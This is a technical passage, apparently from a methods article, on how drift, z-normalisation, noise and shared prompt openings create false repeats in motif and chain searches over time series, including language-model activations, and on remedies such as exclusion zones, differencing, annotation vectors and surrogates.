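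The strict reading of the 2009 definition requires a range motif to be isolated from the rest of the data. No set on the ramp is isolated, because the window after a set's last member is only 0.08 away from that member. Exempting overlapping windows does not change this. If two members at the smallest allowed spacing are within $2r$ of each other, the next window at the same spacing is within $2r$ of the last member, so the set must grow until it is too wide to qualify. The strict reading therefore correctly gives no motif on the ramp, but the same happens in most smooth sequences, so an empty result is weak evidence that a sequence has no motifs.

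The loose reading requires only that no further window can be added to the set. If members may overlap, any 53 consecutive windows of the gentle ramp qualify, because the first and last are 4.16 apart and the limit is 4.2. All 948 such slices are the same size, so choosing the largest, as Schäfer and Leser do, does not single one out. The boundaries of whichever slice a program returns do not correspond to anything in the data.

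A k-Motiflet search returns $k$ windows because its definition requires it to. With the half-window rule, the tightest set consists of windows nine steps apart, and its extent is

$$EF(k) = a \cdot 9 \cdot \sqrt{m}\,(k-1) = 0.72\,(k-1)$$

on the gentle ramp. Each additional window adds 0.72, so the extent is 0.72 for two windows and 6.48 for ten. The ratio of one rise to the previous one is always 1, far below the default threshold of 5, and the elbow plot is a straight line. This is useful, because the $k$-Motiflet itself gives no warning but the curve does.

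The curve can still mislead if the drift pauses. Suppose the ramp stays level for 100 steps before it continues. Ten identical windows fit inside the level stretch at the required spacing. The extent is zero up to $k = 10$ and then rises, so the program reports an elbow at 10. That number measures only the length of the pause divided by the spacing of the windows, but it could be mistaken for a count of occurrences.

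### What z-normalising does to a ramp

All the figures so far use plain distance, but most motif programs z-normalise each window first. Windows on a ramp differ only in height, and z-normalising removes that difference, so the distance between them is zero at every lag.

Widening the exclusion zone reduces the number of matches but does not eliminate them, because windows 500 steps apart are as close as windows 5 steps apart. On the 1,000 windows of the ramp, a single motif set could contain 200 windows with a quarter-window zone, 112 with a half-window zone and 63 with no overlap. Gentle and steep climbs also match, because normalization turns them into the same line. Only a falling stretch looks different from a rising one, and the distance between them is 8, the maximum for two windows.

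The strict reading of the range motif also no longer excludes trivial matches. If overlapping windows may belong to the same set, all 1,000 windows form a range motif, since the distance between any two is zero and no window is left outside. The excursion rule still rejects every match. It would reject a real repeat on the ramp only if the windows in between also stayed within the radius, which a pattern with a distinct shape would normally prevent.

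Germain, Truong and Oudre (2024), in *Linear-trend normalization for multivariate subsequence similarity search*, tested how much drift matters for pair motifs. They planted one 100-step pattern twice in a random walk and added a little noise. In their illustration, the z-normalised search missed the pattern and returned two nearly straight pieces of the random walk.

They repeated the test with random walks of increasing variance, using 200 series for each value. They counted a result as correct if each returned window overlapped its true location by at least half. The z-normalised search was always right with no random walk, but its accuracy began to fall as soon as any was added. When they also removed the best-fitting straight line from each window before comparing it, accuracy stayed high up to a variance of about 0.2 and then declined. The two searches differed only in whether this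 line was removed, so the slopes of the windows must have caused most of the early errors.

The effect was much smaller in real recordings. Germain and colleagues searched for motif sets in four collections of recordings, two of heartbeats, one of pulse measurements and one of arm movements. Removing the line raised the F1 score by at most 0.08, from 0.50 to 0.58 on one of the heartbeat collections, and made no difference for the arm movements. These recordings contain many strong repeats, which make pieces of trend less likely to be returned as motifs. The trend would probably lower the score more in a sequence whose repeats are few or faint.

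Z-normalised distance can also miss a real repeat when the drift changes speed. Germain and colleagues derive the distance between a window and a copy of it with a linear trend added. If the pattern itself has no overall slope, the formula reduces to

$$d^2 = 2m\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + q^2}}\right),$$

where $q$ is the standard deviation of the added trend within the window, divided by that of the pattern. Suppose a pattern with a standard deviation of 0.46 occurs once on level ground and once on a ramp with $a = 0.1$. The trend then varies as much as the pattern does, so $q = 1$ and the two copies are 3.1 apart. Two empty pieces of the ramp are at distance zero and would rank above them. If both copies were on the same slope, they would match exactly.

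### Noise and nearly flat windows

No real read-out is an exact straight line. De Paepe, Janssens and Van Hoecke (2019), in *Eliminating Noise in the Matrix Profile*, estimated the z-normalised distance between two copies of the same sequence after adding independent noise to each:

$$\mathbb{E}[d^2] = (2m+2)\,\frac{\sigma_N^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_N^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_N^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the sequence within the window. The formula applies to any two windows of a noisy ramp, because z-normalising removes the difference in height. The variance of a ramp within a window is $a^2(m^2-1)/12$, which is 0.2125 for $a = 0.1$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the distance is about 2.3.

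(The formula is slightly too high for short windows. It treats the noise in a single value as independent of the noise in the window's mean, although the value is part of the mean. Correcting this replaces $2m + 2$ with $2m - 2$ and lowers the distance to 2.2.)

Unrelated 16-step windows are typically 5.7 apart, and the best chance match among 4,000 windows of white noise would be about 2.8 apart. An ordinary pair of windows from the noisy ramp is closer than that best chance match at every lag.

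The slope affects the two distances in opposite ways. The values in the second column of the table are calculated without noise, and those in the third with the same noise as before.

| Slope $a$ | Largest lag that matches, plain distance | Typical z-normalised distance, any lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 5.7 |
| 0.02 | 26 | 5.3 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |

Slow drift is a bigger problem than fast drift for plain distance, but the reverse is true for z-normalised distance. In the extreme case, where the level is constant, every window matches every other under plain distance. With noise of 0.2, two such windows are typically 1.1 apart, well within the radius of 2.1. Z-normalisation removes the constant level and leaves only the noise, so the windows appear unrelated.

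Projections onto the slow directions in a language model seemed to hold a steady level, so a search using plain distance could return most of a passage as one motif. Z-normalised distance is the greater problem for a read-out that climbs steadily, such as the character count within a long line.

Window length also matters, because a longer window contains more of the climb but the same amount of noise per step. With 16-step windows, z-normalised windows from the gentle ramp of $a = 0.02$ are 5.3 apart, almost as far as unrelated windows, which are 5.7 apart. With 64-step windows, those from the ramp are 5.4 apart and unrelated ones 11.3. A search for paragraph-length motifs can therefore return many matches caused by drift even when a search for phrase-length motifs returns none.

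The first row of the table also shows a difficulty with nearly flat windows. Their standard deviation is tiny, and z-normalising divides by it, which magnifies the noise that is left. De Paepe and colleagues drew three pairs of lines, each pair with a different slope, and added the same noise to each pair. Before z-normalising, the distance between the two lines was the same in every pair. Afterwards, it was 7.61 for the flattest pair, 3.55 for the middle one and 1.81 for the steepest.

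A level stretch will thus look unlike any other level stretch. De Paepe and colleagues studied how this affects the search for anomalies, the windows farthest from their nearest neighbour. They took a sine wave of 2,000 steps, raised ten consecutive values by 0.5, and searched with 150-step windows. Without noise, the search found the altered values at once. After they added noise with a variance of 0.01, the six most anomalous windows all came from the flat parts of the wave, at its crests and troughs. Even when the noise had a variance of 0.0004, less than a thousandth of the wave's own, a flat part occasionally ranked as most anomalous.

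Motif discovery is therefore biased towards slopes. If a sequence alternates between level stretches and steady climbs, the climbs match one another and the level stretches do not, although neither contains a pattern. A projection usually fluctuates a little even when nothing of interest is happening, and z-normalisation magnifies this noise, as De Paepe and colleagues describe. This differs from an inactive sparse autoencoder feature, for which the z-normalised distance is undefined.

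They correct for this by subtracting the expected effect of the noise from each squared distance before looking for the nearest neighbour. The user has to supply the standard deviation of the noise. In the sine wave example, this made the altered values stand out again.

On a drifting sequence, the same correction would make a motif search worse. All windows of a ramp are noisy copies of one line, and the correction brings the distance between two such copies back to about zero, its value without noise. On the gentle ramp, the typical distance would fall from 5.3 to about zero, and a sequence in which noise had masked the drift would become full of matches. The correction is designed to recognise windows that are the same apart from noise, whether or not their common shape is of any interest.

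A better approach for motifs is to identify nearly flat windows and treat them separately. STUMPY lets users supply their own function for deciding which windows are constant, and this function could include any window whose standard deviation is no larger than the noise. This handles level stretches, but a window with a climb that clearly exceeds the noise would not be classed as constant.

### Signs of drift in real output

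On a real sequence, where the false matches aren't known in advance, the easiest sign of drift to check in the search output is the lag between each window and its nearest neighbour. On the ramp with plain distance, all 1,000 nearest neighbours are exactly at the edge of the exclusion zone. If the windows were unrelated, only about two in 1,000 would be at any given lag, counting both directions.

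Noise of 0.2 on the gentle ramp would spread the nearest neighbours over roughly the first ten lags beyond the exclusion zone, so it is better to count all those within, say, 20 steps of its edge. About 4% of nearest neighbours would fall in that range by chance.

A pile-up can also come from a real pattern that recurs at short intervals, such as once per 12-token line. Widening the exclusion zone distinguishes such a pattern from drift. If the first allowed lag increases from 5 to 9, the neighbours on a ramp also move from lag 5 to lag 9, and their distance increases from 0.40 to 0.72. Neighbours one line away stay at lag 12.

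Similarly, the members of a motif set on a ramp are spaced exactly as closely as the exclusion zone allows, so their spacing changes with the zone. Occurrences of a real motif are rarely so regular, and when they are, as in a table or a list, their spacing depends on the text rather than the zone.

A recurrence plot shows this visually. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods*, a guide to the TISEAN software, explains that if a system keeps returning to the same states, the marks cover the plot evenly on average. If the system's behaviour changes over time, the marks gather near the main diagonal. A dark region far from the diagonal indicates a return to an earlier situation.

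Such a region is not always a genuine repeat. In the ramp that rises and then falls, the matches between the two sides are far from the main diagonal. But as one window moves forward in time, its match moves backward, so the marks form a band perpendicular to the diagonal. A repeated pattern runs forward both times, so its marks form a line parallel to the diagonal. The direction of the marks therefore distinguishes a motif from a drift that has reversed.

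A space-time separation plot, which shows distance against lag and helps to choose an exclusion zone, can also reveal drift. *Evidence for chaotic behaviour in pulsar spin-down rates* (2012) gives an example from astronomy. The distances levelled off at around 40 steps, and the researchers excluded pairs less than 100 steps apart to be safe.

On a ramp with plain distance, the curve never levels off, because the distance keeps growing to the end of the sequence. It is therefore clear from the plot that no exclusion zone is wide enough. With z-normalised distance, the plot is easier to misread, because the curve is level from the first few lags, which would normally suggest that a narrow zone is enough. The drift shows in the height of the curve, which for the noisy ramp with $a = 0.1$ is about 2.3, far below the 5.7 that unrelated 16-step windows would give.

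The pile-up at the edge of the zone also disappears after z-normalising, because windows are then no closer at one lag than at another, so an even spread of nearest neighbours does not rule out drift. One can check for it by measuring how much of the variance in the matching windows, before scaling, a straight line explains. For the noisy ramp it is about 84%. A motif whose members are mostly straight lines is probably a piece of trend, unless there is reason to expect the network to compute something that rises at a constant rate.

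Surrogates can also help test whether drift alone would produce matches as close as those found. A surrogate is an artificial series that shares some properties of the data and is otherwise random. *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* describes how to make one with the same autocorrelation as the data, by taking the Fourier transform of the series, keeping the strength of each wave, randomizing its phase and transforming back. The surrogate is as smooth as the original but doesn't keep any of its specific patterns.

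For a motif search, one could make 19 surrogates and find the closest pair in each. The closest pair in the real sequence would be closer than all 19 by luck only 1 time in 20. Shuffling the values would be a much weaker test because it also destroys the smoothness, so almost any drifting sequence would pass.

The method is especially weak on drifting sequences because the Fourier transform treats a series as if it repeated after its last value. If the two ends differ, the repetition creates a jump, which appears in the surrogates as extra roughness along their whole length. This roughness puts their closest pairs farther apart than drift alone would, so the real sequence can appear to contain a motif when it does not. The usual precaution is to cut the series to a stretch whose ends nearly agree. A steady ramp has no such stretch, so one would have to remove its trend before making the surrogates.

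## Which false repeats does an exclusion zone leave, and what can be done?

An exclusion zone only rules out matches at short lags within one sequence. It does not affect matches between windows that are far apart or come from different prompts. In a language model, many such windows are nearly identical for reasons that reveal little about what the model is computing.

### Shared openings and first tokens

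The models discussed here are causal, meaning the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 50 tokens, their activations over those tokens are the same in every layer, apart from rounding. Shared openings are very common with chat models, because the software around them puts the same template, and often the same instructions, before every user's message. A 50-token opening contains 19 windows of 32 tokens, each with an exact copy in every other prompt. A collection of 100 such prompts therefore has 94,050 pairs of windows at distance zero, which rank ahead of every inexact repeat.

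Templates also insert text after the user's message, such as the marker that opens the model's reply. These tokens are the same in every prompt, but the text before them differs, so their windows should match closely but not exactly.

The first token has nothing before it, so its activation is the same in every prompt that starts with that token. The activation vector is also unusually long, so it can dominate any window that contains it. Suppose a projection normally fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1 but equals 10 at the first token of every prompt. After z-normalising, the opening 32-token windows of two unrelated texts are about 3.9 apart. If the value is 100, they are about 0.4 apart. For comparison, a white-noise window's closest match among 4,000 others is about 5.2 away.

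Dropping the first token removes only one window per prompt from a search, but it isn't always enough. In the later layers of Qwen3-8B, Cagnetta and Acevedo sometimes found a second token with a very long activation. In The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, it was usually a digit. When they measured how well sparse autoencoders rebuild activations, they left out every token whose activation had a squared length more than 20 times the layer's median. This removed less than 1% of tokens in each of the five models. The exact threshold hardly mattered, because the very long activations are far longer than the rest. Dropping such a token from the middle of a text removes up to 32 windows from a motif search, since that many can contain it.

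### What all windows of one text have in common

The constant offset that distinguishes legal prose from computer code, for example, also produces false repeats when a search covers several texts. If the offset accounts for 30% of the activations' mean squared length, two windows of the same text are typically $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$ times as far apart as windows of different texts. If windows of different texts are 8 apart, windows of the same text are then about 6.7 apart. The best chance match in the earlier example with 20 independent directions was 7.4 away, so an ordinary pair from one text would rank as a closer match. An exclusion zone does not help, because the offset is the same at every lag.

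Windows of one text can resemble each other even in an untrained network. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the autocorrelation in their toy transformer before training, when each attention layer spreads its attention almost evenly. Every position then receives roughly the average of all the tokens up to that point, so two positions in the same text average over many of the same tokens. The autocorrelation hardly varied with the lag and grew from 0.013 in the first layer to 0.066 in the fourth. Training removed nearly all of this autocorrelation in this network.

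### Searching across prompts

One remedy is to compare each window only with windows from other prompts. Windows from different prompts don't overlap, so a window can't match its own neighbours, and drift within one prompt can't match itself. A genuine repeat still matches at several offsets, so the search has to enforce a minimum distance between matches in the same prompt. This approach misses any pattern that recurs only within a single prompt.

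Shared openings become the best matches in such a search, so each comparison should start after the first token at which the two prompts differ. Subtracting the average over all prompts at each position doesn't remove these matches. Cagnetta and Acevedo subtract this average before computing autocorrelations, which removes whatever depends only on the position in the text. If every prompt has the same opening, the subtraction leaves zero at each of the opening's tokens, so the openings still match exactly.

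### Subtracting each text's average

Subtracting each text's average activation removes the constant offset. This doesn't change Euclidean distances within a text, but it does affect searches across several texts and searches that use cosine distance, which Jaca and colleagues used for their recurrence plots.

In Cagnetta and Acevedo's test, the part of the autocorrelation that depends on token order remained, so slow change within a text is still present. If a text covers one topic in its first half and another in its second, its average lies between the two, and windows within each half still resemble one another after that average is subtracted.

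In Llama-3-8B and Pythia-160M, as in Gemma 2 2B, this remainder followed the persistence of sparse autoencoder features across layers more closely than the full autocorrelation did. Gemma 2 9B was an exception, and its correlation on The Pile fell from 0.60 with the full autocorrelation to 0.54 with the remainder.

Subtracting a prompt's average activation can cause problems. In a 100-token prompt, a first-token activation 100 times longer than the rest shifts the average by the length of a whole ordinary activation, so it must be excluded from the average. Subtraction can also hide shared openings. If two prompts have unrelated averages that each make up 30% of the mean squared length, the distance between their identical openings rises from zero to about two thirds of the distance between unrelated windows. The openings no longer look like copies, but they still rank among the closest matches.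 Cagnetta and Acevedo also caution that the average may itself encode information that matters throughout the text.

### Differencing

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one, $x_t - x_{t-1}$, which turns a ramp with slope $a$ into a constant $a$. As with any level stretch, z-normalisation is then needed to remove the constant, leaving only unrelated noise to compare.

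The effect on trivial matches depends on how smooth the sequence is. For sequences from earlier sections, the table gives the autocorrelation at lag 1 and the z-normalised distance between neighbouring 32-step windows. The feature's values are based on the assumption that runs stop at random.

| Sequence | Autocorrelation before | Autocorrelation after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
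| White noise | 0 | −0.5 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Feature active in runs of 1.8 tokens | 0.42 | −0.29 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| Slow wandering | 0.99 | −0.005 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Smooth bumps | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Differencing turns a slowly wandering series into something close to white noise, so its trivial matches disappear. Smooth bumps remain smooth after differencing, so a search on them still needs an exclusion zone.

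However, differencing amplifies noise relative to a smooth signal. It doubles the variance of independent noise but multiplies the variance of the underlying sequence by $2(1-\rho(1))$. This multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $1-\rho(1)$, which is 0.01 for the smooth bumps. Suppose a stretch of bumps occurs twice, with noise that has 1% of the signal's variance. The two copies are 0.8 apart before differencing and 5.7 apart afterwards, which is a worse match than the best chance match in white noise. Subtracting the best-fitting line from each window, as Germain and colleagues do, also removes ramps but does not amplify the noise in this way.

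### Separating the predictable part from the novel part

Another way to remove slow change is to split each activation into a predictable part and a novel part, using the method of Lubana and colleagues, and search only the novel part. At each token, a trained attention mechanism combines the earlier activations into a single direction. The predictable part is the projection of the current activation onto that direction. The novel part is the remainder, which is perpendicular to that direction, and the method describes it with a few sparse features.

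The method needs training for each model and layer, but a more serious problem is that it may remove genuine repeats. If a pattern occurs twice in one text, the context of the second occurrence includes the first. Attention is good at finding earlier occurrences, so much of the second one could count as predictable. The method would then remove most of the second occurrence's content but keep the first's, which was new, and the search might miss the match. This problem should be smaller in a search across prompts, where neither occurrence is in the other's context.

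A simpler way to remove slow change is to delete the directions that carry it. In the exploratory experiment on Gemma 2 2B, removing the 31 slow directions also made other slow projections fast, including ones fitted separately on different documents. Removing the 31 leading principal components worked just as well, while removing 256 random directions had little effect. But the principal components carry more of the activations' variation than any other 31 directions, so deleting them also removes a lot of variation that isn't slow.

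### Is the slow part worth keeping?

Slow change may be the computation a researcher is looking for, though most of these remedies treat it as a nuisance. Lubana and colleagues found that the predictable part divided stories into events and traced smooth paths through conversations between a user and an assistant. It also reflected the correct reading of garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boats", which readers misinterpret at first. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's toy transformer, the slow part consisted of the hidden symbols that the network had to infer to predict later tokens. The character count that Gurnee and colleagues found climbs steadily along each line, so differencing would reduce a long line to a nearly constant stretch and a drop.

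On the other hand, the slow directions in Gemma 2 2B mostly seemed to track the kind of web page, and a search that repeatedly returns the page's template is not much use. If a researcher chose a direction because it tracks a quantity the model computes, its slow changes are probably worth keeping. With whole activation vectors, there is no such reason to keep the slow changes, so it makes sense to run the search both with and without them. A motif that appears only when they are included needs other evidence that it is more than drift.

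### Annotation vectors

Instead of changing the activations, one can change the ranking of the results. Dau and Keogh give every window a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for windows that the user doesn't want. These scores form an annotation vector $A$, which corrects the matrix profile $P$:

$$P'_i = P_i + (1 - A_i)\,\max(P).$$

A window's distance stays the same if its score is 1. If its score is 0, its distance increases by the largest distance in the profile, so it can't rank ahead of any window with a score of 1. Intermediate scores add less, which may not be enough to demote exact copies. Suppose a shared opening matches at distance 0, a genuine repeat matches at distance 3, and the largest distance is 8. A score of 0.7 raises the opening's distance to only 2.4, so it still ranks first.

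The annotation vector can reflect anything the user knows. Dau and Keogh handled the calibration signal in the electrocardiogram by marking one example by hand, measuring its distance to every other window, and giving a score of 0 to the area around each close match. This is easier for a language model because the researcher has the text behind every activation. The researcher could give a score of 0 to every window that lies in a template or repeats an earlier passage word for word.

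Drift needs a different score. Dau and Keogh describe a brain recording with two similar disturbances, caused by movement, in which the closest pair was instead two vaguely rising stretches. They attribute this to a bias towards simple shapes, which tend to be closer together than complicated ones even when both pairs look equally similar to a person. As a remedy, they score each window by its complexity,

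$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} (x_{i+1} - x_i)^2},$$

rescaled so that the simplest window gets 0 and the most complex gets 1. They tested this on 1,000 random walks of 20,000 steps, each with two planted patterns of the same general type. An ordinary search returned windows that overlapped the patterns in 16.3% of cases. With complexity scores, the figure was 99.9%. A cruder score, which counts how often a window crosses zero, reached only 38.7%, so the choice of annotation matters a great deal.

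Complexity scores could fail on activations in three ways. Noise is complex, so noisy stretches score higher than smooth patterns. If the first token's value is 100 and the others fluctuate by about 1, the window that contains the first token gets a score of 1 and every other window gets less than about 0.1. On an exact ramp, every window is equally complex, so the rescaling divides by zero.

Correcting the matrix profile with any annotation vector can also miss genuine repeats, because the profile stores only each window's nearest neighbour and the correction doesn't look for another. If a window worth keeping has its nearest neighbour in a template, its genuine repeat elsewhere isn't found. Excluding the template before the search avoids this, but every change to the exclusions then requires a new search.

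### Time series chains

A time series chain makes gradual change part of the definition. Zhu, Imamura and colleagues introduced it in *Matrix Profile VII* (2017) for patterns that change a little each time they recur, so that the last occurrence may look nothing like the first. For each window, they find the nearest neighbour among earlier windows (the left neighbour) and among later ones (the right neighbour). A chain is a list of windows $C_1, C_2, \dots, C_k$ in time order such that

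$$\text{right}(C_i) = C_{i+1} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{left}(C_{i+1}) = C_i.$$

Their example uses windows of a single number: 47, 32, 1, 22, 2, 58, 3, 36, 4, −5, 5, 40. The longest chain is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. It ends at 5 because the right neighbour of 5 is 40, whose left neighbour is 36, not 5.

In the blood pressure of a patient on a tilting table, the longest chain showed a small notch in each heartbeat that sank steadily after the tilt began. The chain included no heartbeats from before the tilt, although those closely resembled one another. In a language model, a chain might follow how the model processes successive items of a list while keeping a running total.

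On a plain ramp, however, the drift itself does produce chains. The earlier ramp has 1,000 windows of 16 steps and a slope of 0.02. Zhu and colleagues allow matches at lags of at least a quarter of a window, which is 4 steps here. Under plain distance, every window's right neighbour starts four steps later and its left neighbour four steps earlier, so both conditions always hold. The windows form four interleaved chains of 250. Neighbouring members of a chain are 0.32 apart, and its two ends are almost 80 apart.

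This chain isn't exactly a false result, because a chain's members need not all be alike and the ramp does change gradually. But nothing recurs in it, and the length of 250 is just the number of windows divided by the smallest allowed lag.

The result is quite different when windows are z-normalised, as in Zhu and colleagues' work. All windows of an exact ramp are then at distance zero from one another, so the neighbours depend on how the program breaks ties. Their published procedure keeps the earliest candidate in both directions, which makes the first window the left neighbour of all the others and gives a longest chain of two. With noise, a z-normalised ramp is one shape repeated many times with small random differences. In a similar test by Zhu and colleagues, with 100 noisy copies of one pattern, the longest chain had 5.04 members on average. The chain function in STUMPY (2019) takes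 lists of neighbours as input, so whether it reports a ramp depends on the distance measure used to find those neighbours.

Under plain distance, noise can also make the 2017 definition miss a ramp, because a chain breaks when two windows aren't each other's nearest neighbours. A more tolerant 2020 version follows only the left neighbours, starting from the latest window, and requires the path to keep going in roughly the same direction. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Time Series Chain Discovery with Incremental Nearest Neighbors*, point out that the 2020 version can also include unchanging windows from before the drift began. Their own version instead relaxes the condition on right neighbours. In essence, the later window only has to be closer to the earlier one than everything after itself, rather than the closest of all the windows that follow the earlier one.

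They tested the three versions on synthetic series, each containing a ten-member chain and ten decoys that resembled the chain's first member. The average F1 score was 0.23 for the 2017 version, 0.60 for the 2020 version and 0.74 for theirs.

The later versions tolerate more noise, which probably also makes them more likely to report drift. Zhang and colleagues rank chains by effective length, which is the distance between a chain's two ends divided by the largest distance between neighbouring members. This favours steady change in one direction, so a ramp ranks highly because it changes at a constant rate. With their exclusion zone of half a window, the ramp gives chains of 125 windows with an effective length of 124.

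Widening the exclusion zone exposes drift in chains as it does in motif sets, because the members of a drift-produced chain move apart as the zone widens. A chain with one member per list item is harder to judge, because a fixed pattern on top of a ramp would also produce it. If the windows that start halfway between items form an equally long chain, with the same distances between neighbours, drift alone can explain the change from item to item.
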